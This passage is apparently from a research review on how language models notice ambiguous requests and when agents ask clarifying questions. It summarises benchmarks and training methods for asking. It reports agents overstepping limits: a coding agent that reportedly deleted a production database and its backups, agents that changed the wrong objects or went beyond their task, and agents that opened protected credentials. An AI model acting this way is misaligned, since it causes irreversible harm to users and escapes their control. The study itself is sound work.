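A model might detect that a question has more than one reading even if it can't identify the right one. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared ambiguous questions such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with clarified versions that added, for example, "in Russia". Probes distinguished the two kinds with 91–97% accuracy in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the signal came from one neuron in two of the models and from three neurons in the third. The researchers then altered those neurons while the models read ambiguous questions they had always answered directly, and the models declined to answer or pointed out the ambiguity in 12–52% of cases.

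The clarified questions were also longer, and the probes may have detected that difference. In Mistral 7B, the one important neuron was number 2070. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had reported abnormally large values at this position in the same model. Zhang and colleagues averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens in a question. If one token supplies most of a neuron's total, the average falls as the question gets longer, and the probe could be measuring length. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why altering the neurons changed the models' replies in the expected direction.

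*FinInteract* (2026), a test with ambiguous financial questions, acknowledges the same weakness. Its probes detected ambiguity in open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. They also identified the type of ambiguity, which is harder to explain by added text, though each type may have its own typical wording. The signal also appeared in base models, so it does not depend on assistant training.

To have a belief about what a request means, a model needs the possible readings and a weight for each, so even perfect detection of ambiguity would not be enough. Models can often write the readings down. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a model lists up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. For "What other state ruled it?", one interpretation is that the question concerns the predecessor of Bohemia, and the answer is Greater Moravia. But listing readings on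 demand does not show that a model weighs them when it simply answers. *Knowing but Not Showing*, for instance, explains to the model what makes a question ambiguous before asking for the possible interpretations.

A model also cannot weigh a reading it has no information about. *What Is a Clarification?* gives the example of a question about *The Jungle Book*, which could mean either of two films. A model that has information about only one will treat the question as unambiguous, and could be fully confident that it understood the user without good reason to be.

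### Doubt about the request and doubt about the answer

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* pointed out that a model's answers to the same question can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model is unsure of the facts. If the question is ambiguous, only the user can settle what they meant.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two by clarifying the question before the model answers. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?" A model generates several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and answers the question with each one attached. If the answers differ from one clarification to the next, the doubt came from the request. If the model still wavers after a clarification, it is unsure of the answer. With $X$ for the request, $C$ for the clarification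 and $Y$ for the answer, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(Y\mid X)=I(Y;C\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y\mid X,C)\big].$$

Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out the answers are. The mutual information $I$ is the part of the spread that depends on which clarification the model received, and the last term is the average spread that remains after clarification. A 70/30 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.88 bits. All 0.88 bits come from ambiguity in the request if the model gives one firm answer for each reading, and from uncertainty about the answer if the split stays at 70/30 under every clarification.

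When two readings lead to the same answer, the method finds no uncertainty about the request. This is sensible, because a clarifying question would not change the answer. The method also finds no uncertainty when a model is confidently wrong under every clarification, because entropy measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are true.

The results depend on clarifications that a model has to write. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a problem with a related method, which has a model rephrase the question several times and compares the answers. The model has to interpret an ambiguous question before rephrasing it, and may settle on one reading. All the rephrasings can then share that reading, so comparing their answers would miss the ambiguity. The paper found that perturbing the question instead of paraphrasing it separated ambiguous questions from clear ones more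 reliably.

### Holding a distribution and deciding with it

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to one reading of "delete the old database" and 30% to the other, and that these probabilities are exactly right. It produces its reply by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. It will act on the first reading 70% of the time and on the second 30% of the time, without ever asking which one the user meant.

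The formula for in-context learning shows why no question appears. The probability of a question is

$$p(\text{question}\mid x)=\sum_z p(\text{question}\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

Someone who knows which reading is right has no reason to ask which one is meant. If the model has learned only from replies by people who understood the request, its probability of asking is therefore zero under each reading and zero overall, however evenly its belief is divided between them. But real training text includes replies from people who were confused and asked. A model that imitates such text will ask about as often as they did, whether or not a question is worthwhile in the case at hand.

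If the first few words of the reply happen to concern last year's customer records, the model conditions on them, and the rest of the reply follows that reading. The user sees one coherent, confident answer, with no sign that three in ten users would have received a different one.

As with the 60/40 split among raters, sampling a reading serves fewer people than always choosing the likelier one, 58 in 100 rather than 70. With the values from the harmful version of the database example, the average value is 1.6 for sampling, 4 for always choosing the likelier reading, and 6 for asking. All three policies start from the same belief. Developers often make sampling less random, which moves the model towards always choosing the likelier reading but does not make it ask.

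### What preference training does to confidence

A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary pretraining should produce calibration over the meanings of answers, as long as the model can predict its likely answers before it starts writing. The argument does not cover reinforcement learning, which rewards particular replies instead of training the model to match the frequencies in text, and so may make the model less calibrated.

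Tuning does make calibration worse in practice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1%. With the chat formatting that assistants normally use, the total increase in calibration error was 15.8%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that after RLHF or DPO, models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it is correct. Further fine-tuning can largely repair this.

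These three studies measure calibration about facts, not about intent. A model is calibrated about intent if the readings it gives a 70% probability are what the user meant 70% of the time. A model could have either kind of calibration without the other.

The closest evidence concerns how well context can override a model's usual responses. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares three model families before and after post-training. Current post-training methods helped models use knowledge they already had, but made them worse at shifting to an unfamiliar pattern of responses described or illustrated in the prompt. They could also reduce the range of valid answers models gave. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) likewise finds that models lose more of this flexibility as training pressure increases. An assistant with this weakness would be slow to give up its usual reading of a request when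 a user gave signs of meaning something else.

Overconfidence about what a request means would also make an assistant that otherwise decided well ask fewer questions. If training raised its confidence in the more likely database from 70% to 98% without any new evidence, its estimate of the expected loss from acting without asking would fall from 6 to 0.4. That is below the loss of 4 from asking, so the assistant would go ahead, and it would still delete the wrong database 30% of the time.

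However, preference training cannot fully explain why models make poor inferences about users. Qiu and colleagues also gave the flight task to models that had only been pretrained, and those models did not learn the user's preferences meaningfully better.

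## When assistants ask and when they guess

Researchers test how agents respond to ambiguity by removing part of the instructions from a fully specified task and recording whether the agent asks a question, goes ahead or stops. If an agent is uncertain about its objective, it should ask more often when the request is more ambiguous or the stakes are higher. How often it asks may also depend on how easily it can reach the user, but otherwise the same model should respond to the same request in much the same way wherever it runs.

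### Vague targets

In 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, while working on a task meant only for a test environment. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* as a case where the instruction left its scope open. They built a test, UnderSpecBench, from 69 kinds of routine software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They based each one on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

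Each task began with one fully explicit request, which was varied in three ways. Each version states the intended action at one of four levels of clarity, identifies the object at one of four levels of precision, and places the action either on a contained system or on a shared one where mistakes spread and nobody can undo them. This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

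After each run, a program compared the system's state with its state before the run. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent carried out the intended action and nothing more. An agent could fail by changing the wrong object or by doing more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness. A harness is the software that gives a model context, runs its tools and determines how it can reach the user. Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 all ran in a harness called OpenCode. Haiku also ran in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini also ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. All five combinations ran fully autonomously, with nobody approving individual commands.

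When the request named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes, and 9.6% changed a wrong object. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% changed a wrong object. Yet agents acted only a little less often, in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets compared with 70.9% with exact ones. In the logs, they picked a plausible object from whatever they found on the system and acted on it without checking. Vague wording about the action itself had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

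The paper's abstract reports violations in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, agents changed the wrong object or went too far in 27.0–46.3%, depending on the configuration.

The agents asked more questions as targets became vaguer, but not enough to prevent most of the mistakes. They did not reliably ask more as the intended action became vaguer. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs as the action went from clearest to vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees four matching branches can easily ask which one the user means, while a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. If so, agents ask when a question is easy to put into words, not necessarily when the answer would be most useful.

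### Higher stakes

The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared system. These pooled figures are skewed towards DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83% of its runs at either level. Three of the other four configurations acted 3 to 5 percentage points less often when the stakes were higher, and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex acted slightly more often. Haiku in Claude Code also asked slightly more often, in 47.1% of high-stakes runs compared with 42.0% of low-stakes runs. Some configurations may therefore respond to stakes, but only slightly.

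Ji and colleagues explain that a larger potential for damage does not lead the agents to ask a question, because it signals danger without revealing any missing fact. This may describe the agents well, but it does not justify their behavior. In the database example, the same fact was missing at both levels of harm, and only the harm made it worth asking about.

Two features of the test could make agents look less sensitive to stakes than they are. The researchers changed only the wording, so an agent that inspected the system to judge the possible damage would have found the same files either way. The averages also include requests for which stakes should make little difference, such as completely clear ones, where there is usually nothing to ask. But with the vaguest targets, agents still acted in most runs and were usually wrong, so they had plenty of room to become more careful. People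 in the kitchen experiment barely responded to stakes either.

The agents also exceeded the scope of their tasks most often where a mistake would have the widest effects. When the task was to change a single object, such as an issue in a tracker or a stored file, they did so in 14–38% of runs, depending on the type of task. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. Those tasks involve settings that many services share, so an edit that looks local can change how the whole system behaves.

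Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and larger ones might do better. Ji and colleagues describe their results as a stress test of autonomous operation and don't treat the rates as a forecast of accidents where people review each command.

### Limits the user leaves out

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and a wider range of omissions. It adapted 48 tasks, including scheduling meetings, repairing software and compiling sales reports, and used seven versions of each. One version states everything. Each of the other six makes one kind of information either ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use), or the limits on what the agent may do. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

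The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. An agent completed a run if it produced the required result through the required steps. It complied if it stayed within the limits in the full instructions, including any missing from the version it received. When agents received the full instructions, they completed 77.0% of runs and complied in 98.7%.

| Incomplete information | Runs with a question | Completion | Compliance |
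|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Limits ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Limits missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents asked questions most often when the request left out the goal, but even then they asked in fewer than a third of runs. One such request named an input file and listed some restrictions without saying what to do with the file. Agents also sometimes stopped without asking. In a sample of 141 runs without a goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left the task unfinished and stayed within the limits in 112 runs, but it asked a question in only 55 of those.

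When the instructions left out the limits, agents completed as much work as with full instructions (77.5%) but stayed within the limits in only 4.7% of runs. Every run that finished the task broke at least one limit. The agents seldom asked what they were allowed to do.

It is debatable whether breaking an unstated limit should count against an agent. In one task, the agent has to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the tool that retrieves the packet warns that it exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing limits omits the ban, shortens the tool description to "Get the complete validation packet for this task", and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is then doing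 what the request suggests, with no evidence that the user would object, so even an assistant that is ideally uncertain about its objectives would have little reason to ask.

The instructions for writing these versions permitted such hints, so other tasks may contain them too. The fall to 4.7% is therefore poor evidence that agents disregard what users want. It does show the risk of forgetting to state a limit and relying on the agent to infer it, especially when tool descriptions are misleading.

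The version with ambiguous limits is a fairer test because its instructions indicate that some limit applies. They tell the agent to decide whether it needs a readiness profile and not to retrieve clearly secret material. Agents still asked in only 5.8% of these runs and broke the limits in more than half. But the tool descriptions presented the restricted material as part of the submission process, so some of these mistakes are understandable too. UnderSpecBench is less open to this objection when the target is vague, because the agent can usually see that several objects match the request.

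Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average for the same model, harness and task under full instructions. The success rate, which counts only runs with both completion and compliance, rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the instructions lacked the goal. It rose only from 0% to 3.2% when they lacked the limits, because agents asked questions in so few of those runs. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent has done no damage before asking.

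### Agents that can get an answer

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing collections and deleted one or two details to make 285 incomplete versions. They gave agents a tool to question a simulated user, a language model that could see the original instructions. They also ran agents on each version to find out whether the missing information mattered. In some versions it was critical, meaning the agents always failed without it. In others, the outcome varied from run to run, or the agents reliably worked out the answer themselves.

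The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question. Pu and colleagues did not report a result for Claude Opus 4.5 on code repair.

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
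| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

These rates are much higher than those in AM-Bench, but the researchers had told the agents that the task might be missing critical information and to use the tool to ask for it.

Assistants often did better when their questions were answered. In the tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. It had solved all of the tasks with the original instructions. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on these tasks but gained less from each one than any other model. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for too much in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything.

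Asking less often was sometimes reasonable. An agent that repairs code can find many missing details in the code itself. Only 31 of the 100 incomplete code-repair tasks lacked a critical detail, compared with 50 of the 100 tool-use tasks. But on those 31, Sonnet 4.5 solved 48% with the tool available, compared with 96% given full instructions. GPT-5.2, which asked far more often, solved 71% with the tool and 72% with full instructions. Sonnet evidently failed to ask in many cases where an answer would have helped.

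It also mattered whether the instructions were vague or missing a detail. Gemini 3 Flash solved 19.2% of tasks when Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", compared with 29.6% when they deleted it. They suggest that a vague phrase leads an agent to make a confident assumption, while an obvious gap is easier to notice. Similarly, agents in AM-Bench asked more often when information about goals or context was missing than when it was ambiguous.

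The same researchers tested whether agents ask less when answering is more of a burden to the user. They added a note to Sonnet 4.5's instructions describing the user's situation. In 300 attempts with each note, it asked 266 questions when the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, 241 when the user was doing other work but available, and 124 when the user was a busy executive. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing detail was critical and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was the executive. The other combinations fell in between.

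The value of information predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence in these studies that an assistant can adjust its questions to both their benefit and their burden on the user. But the notes did more than describe the user. One included an instruction not to guess, and another an instruction to interrupt the executive only to prevent a factual failure, so Sonnet may have been following those instructions without judging for itself how much a question would burden the user. A note that mentioned only how busy the user was would be a better test.

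A question also loses value if it comes too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the incomplete tasks, removed the agent's ability to ask, and supplied the missing detail at a set point in the work. Their clearest results come from the tool-use tasks:

| When the detail arrives | Solved, goal missing | Solved, data source missing |
|---|---:|---:|
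| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal may spend its early steps building the wrong thing, whereas one that lacks a data source can search for it. Each column is based on only 18 or 28 pairings of a model with a task, so small differences mean little. When the goal was missing in code repair, agents solved 71% of tasks even if it was supplied 90% of the way through, and 46% if it was never supplied. Code repair is therefore an exception to the abstract's claim that information arriving after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking.

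Gulati and colleagues then restored the question tool and ran three models through 300 sessions of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet but succeeded in fewer of these difficult sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

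### The same model in different surroundings

Gulati and colleagues used the same added instruction as Pu and colleagues and drew their office tasks from the same set, but the three models asked much less often. The rate fell from 87% to 52% for GPT-5.2, from 79% to 23% for Sonnet 4.5, and from 32% to zero for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since the 300 sessions covered only seven of the tasks in the set. Still, a model's rate of asking in one experiment is not a fixed property of the model.

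UnderSpecBench offers a cleaner comparison because it gave the same models the same prompts in two harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a dry run. Haiku 4.5 changed less, from 44.5% in Claude Code to 38.3% in OpenCode. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask depends largely on the model, and that the harness affects whether the model expresses that tendency as a question. They suspect that Codex-5.1-mini asks more in Codex because Codex has an explicit tool for asking the user, but they did not test this by adding or removing the tool.

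In AM-Bench, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for agents in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. Excluding NullClaw, the rate of asking varied more between models than between harnesses, so NullClaw accounts for almost all of the large harness effect in this study. Agents in NullClaw also asked more often than the others when the instructions were complete, by about 6 percentage points, so part of its effect was a general increase in asking.

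NullClaw's effect varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). The harnesses differ in how they present tools, what they let an agent do and how they handle permissions, and the comparison does not show which of these differences matters.

A model that is uncertain about its objective could reasonably ask more often in some harnesses than in others. A tool for asking the user indicates that someone is available and will receive the question, which gives the model more reason to ask. But in AM-Bench the tasks were the same in every harness, and no question received a reply in any of them. If DeepSeek V4 Pro were weighing how likely and how serious a mistake was, it is hard to see why it would ask almost sixteen times as often in one harness as in another. The difference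 is easier to explain if the model learned to respond to particular cues in its surroundings.

### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results from about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and takes the result as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty.

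It also used Claude to classify why Claude Code had stopped work, in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---:|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
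| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were about an unclear request. But offering a choice between approaches can also show what the user wants, even when the request was clear. Together, these two kinds of stops made up close to half of the total, and they gave Claude Code a chance to learn what the user wanted while it was working. Requests for credentials or approval usually serve other purposes.

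Complexity is an imperfect measure of ambiguity. A complex task involves more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions would ask more on complex tasks even if it were no better at noticing unclear requests. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before acting, may affect the numbers.

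The field data also can't show how often Claude should have asked and did not. If it guesses wrong about which branch the user meant, no question appears in the record, and the user may not notice the mistake until much later. Ji and colleagues could count these errors because they knew the intended target of every request. The two results can both be true, since Claude Code may ask more as tasks get harder and still guess in many cases where a question would have prevented an error.

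Another difference is whether a user is available to answer. People in interactive sessions can reply within seconds, whereas the AM-Bench agents received no replies, and Codex ran there in a non-interactive mode. An agent gains nothing by asking if it can tell that nobody will answer, so some of the guessing in laboratory tests is more reasonable, though an agent could still stop before an action it cannot undo.

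Everyday users have other ways to catch a wrong guess. According to the *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, the agent needs the user's permission for actions such as running commands and editing files, unless the user has turned on automatic approval. This kind of check, which UnderSpecBench removed, lets an agent propose its best guess for the user to accept or reject, so it has less need to ask first.

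Permission prompts are a weaker check in practice than they seem. Claude Code users approve 93% of them, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. Anthropic's field study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in, which catches a mistaken edit but may come too late to stop a database from being deleted.

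Everyday work may also rarely test how an agent responds to stakes. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. An agent that ignored stakes would seldom cause lasting damage in such work. Ji and colleagues based their tasks on incidents in which a misdirected command had been destructive, which made the same weakness much easier to see.

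The Claude Code data end in early 2026, and most of the laboratory tests used small models or models from 2025. The newest models tested, the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 models in AM-Bench, still asked questions in only 7–18% of runs with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete and the lowest when they were not, and Luna also asked the fewest questions. More capable models may guess correctly more often but will not necessarily ask more, and in some tests greater reasoning effort has led to fewer questions.

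## How training discourages or teaches clarifying questions

Raters who compare two replies usually see a clarifying question before anyone has answered it. This may be part of the reason assistants so often guess what a user wants instead of asking. Researchers have tried several ways of scoring questions by what they lead to.

### Rating a question too early

Suppose a request has two readings and the model has written two replies. One answers the likelier reading in full, and the other asks which reading the user means. Training then proceeds like this:

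1. A rater compares the replies. The answer is complete, while the question has so far given the user nothing but a little extra work.
2. The rater prefers the answer, and training makes the model more likely to answer at once.
3. Nobody continues the conversation from the question, so the rater never sees the user's reply or the better answer that would have followed it.

Even if a rater scores that better answer in another comparison, the credit goes to the answer and not to the question that led to it. In the earlier example with two readings, a question was worth 8 because it led to a right answer worth 10, minus 2 for the burden on the user. A rater who judges only the text on the screen sees the burden but not the right answer that follows. The vote is a separate problem, because it can rank a question below the majority's answer even when raters value the question at the full 8.

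A rater judging a clarifying question could try to imagine the rest of the conversation, but would have to guess what the user would say and how well the model would use it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that assistants seldom ask because raters find this hard and instead choose complete answers that presume too much.

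*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the effect. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words with a specific software library. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user never requested. The other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the code. An automatic check of the solution gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated two or three more turns before scoring, the question scored much higher.

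### Preference data and questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied conversational grounding, the work people do to make sure they understand each other. They took 100 human conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message, given the conversation so far. GPT-4 labelled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these than the human messages they replaced. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

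To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral 7B and saved ten checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during DPO. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model agreed with people about where in a conversation to clarify, after allowing for chance. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on agreement, but agreement fell as DPO progressed (correlation −0.78).

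The model asked for clarification at a rate of 0.5% after fine-tuning and 0.9% after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error, but it placed its questions less well after DPO. In a separate set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, DPO lowered the frequency of all three kinds of message by 12% on average and agreement with people by 42.5%.

The DPO data for Mistral may explain part of this. Questions of any kind appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that training on such data teaches models that asking is undesirable. However, the preferences were synthetic, and the count includes rhetorical questions and polite offers of more help. The gap therefore does not show that anyone undervalued useful clarifying questions, and some of the rejected questions may have been unhelpful.

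### Scoring a reply by what follows

Zhang and colleagues tested the timing problem more directly by changing when the scoring happens. They used short factual questions for which several annotators had supplied different correct answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. The model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied according to the answer they had in mind, and the model then answered each of them. The clarifying question was scored by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and a direct answer by the share of users it suited. If 60% of users want one answer and 40% another, a good question can score 100%, while giving the majority's answer directly scores 60%, so this method also avoids the problem with votes.

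They trained three models to ask questions, then trained each one with DPO on candidate questions it had written. In one version, an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, ranked the candidates. In the other, the simulated outcomes determined the ranking. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model recovered with the share of its own answers that were right.

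| Model | Before DPO | Questions ranked by the reward model | Questions ranked by outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by their results helped all three models by at least 5 points, while judging them as soon as they were asked barely helped two of the three. All these models asked a question every time, so the experiment compares good questions with bad ones, not asking with answering directly. The outcome scores also used the annotated answers, which the reward model never saw, so some of the advantage may come from that extra information rather than from waiting for the results.

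CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations and open-ended work. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ a possible reply and $g$ the user's goal, the reply's score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h,m,f\mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ stands for the turns that might come next and $R$ scores the whole conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and knows the goal. $R$ adds a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on document writing, coding and mathematics. Compared with the same model under an instruction to ask questions, it solved 13.0% of the coding problems instead of 11.0%, and 16.5% of the mathematics problems instead of 12.5%.

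One of their comparisons isolates timing better than the factual questions do, because only the number of simulated future turns varied. On the document task, they applied the same reward components to the reply alone, with no simulated future turns. The resulting model wrote worse documents, used more words and was less interactive than models trained with one, two or three future turns.

### Rewarding the question itself

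*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also judges questions when they are asked, but by a different standard. It trained an agent on deliberately ambiguous synthetic booking conversations, with a simulated user replying to the agent's questions. The agent earns points for reasoning and then asking a question in a set format, and more points if a language model judges the question relevant, specific and clear. It earns nothing for completing the booking. The agent's success rate on a standard set of booking tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%, and the conversations did not get longer. So a judge can recognize useful questions before anyone answers them if it is told what to look for. However, the agent gets full marks for format only when its output contains a question, so the reward gives it little reason not to ask.

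Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price of asking into the reward. Their assistant can answer directly, list answers to several readings, or ask one question first. Its reward is

$$\text{accuracy}-\alpha\times(\text{questions asked})-\beta\times(\text{words in the answer}),$$

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt states $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which vary from one conversation to the next. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 12 points, the assistant should ask when $\alpha$ is 2 and not when it is 20. This is the value-of-information rule from earlier, with accuracy as the payoff.

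Gemma 2 9B plays both the assistant and the user, but only the user's copy is given the intended reading of the request. Training samples many conversations for each request, finds the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all the readings, and fine-tunes the assistant on good examples of that sequence. Averaging matters because a lucky guess can get a higher reward than a sensible question in any single conversation.

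The set-up resembles an assistance game in which the human's side is fixed. The reward formula is also fixed before training, which supports Shah's point that a fixed training signal can produce a system that learns during the conversation what someone wants.

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues used to train the question-asking model described earlier, gives credit for information. GPT-4o plays the user and knows the true intention. After each reply from this user, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the credit is 0.3 times the logarithm of 3, or about 0.33. The bonus for asking about ambiguous requests, and the matching penalty for asking about clear ones, come on top of this and of the score for the final answer. The researchers removed these parts in turn and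 tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial reports:

| What the reward includes | Answer score (F1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and information credit | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

In the first row, the score already comes after any questions and replies, which removes the timing problem, but the model still hardly asks. It had never asked in tests before reinforcement learning began, and training can only reinforce questions the model asks. The bonus gets it to start asking, and the information credit mainly improves the questions, for example by replacing "Could you provide more context?" with "Which period are you asking about?"

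A question can draw out information without being useful, as the example of the wall paint and the cake showed. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a question's value by experiment. The agent continues a conversation repeatedly from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some runs it first asks a given question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The question's value to that agent is the difference in average task score between the two sets of runs. By this measure, a question has no value to an agent that can't use the answer, even if the answer reveals a lot.

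The agent learns from these task scores, while a small separate network learns to predict the value of each question. In use, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B plays the user and judges the results. When questions to explore in training were chosen by expected information instead of predicted value, success on airline customer-service tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%.

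On a test that mixes vague and fully specified instructions, the CLEAT agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. Across all instructions, it chose correctly between asking and going ahead 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 67.9% for a version of CollabLLM trained on the same base. Because its overall accuracy is lower than its accuracy on vague instructions, the agent must have asked unnecessarily on at least 16% of the clear ones.

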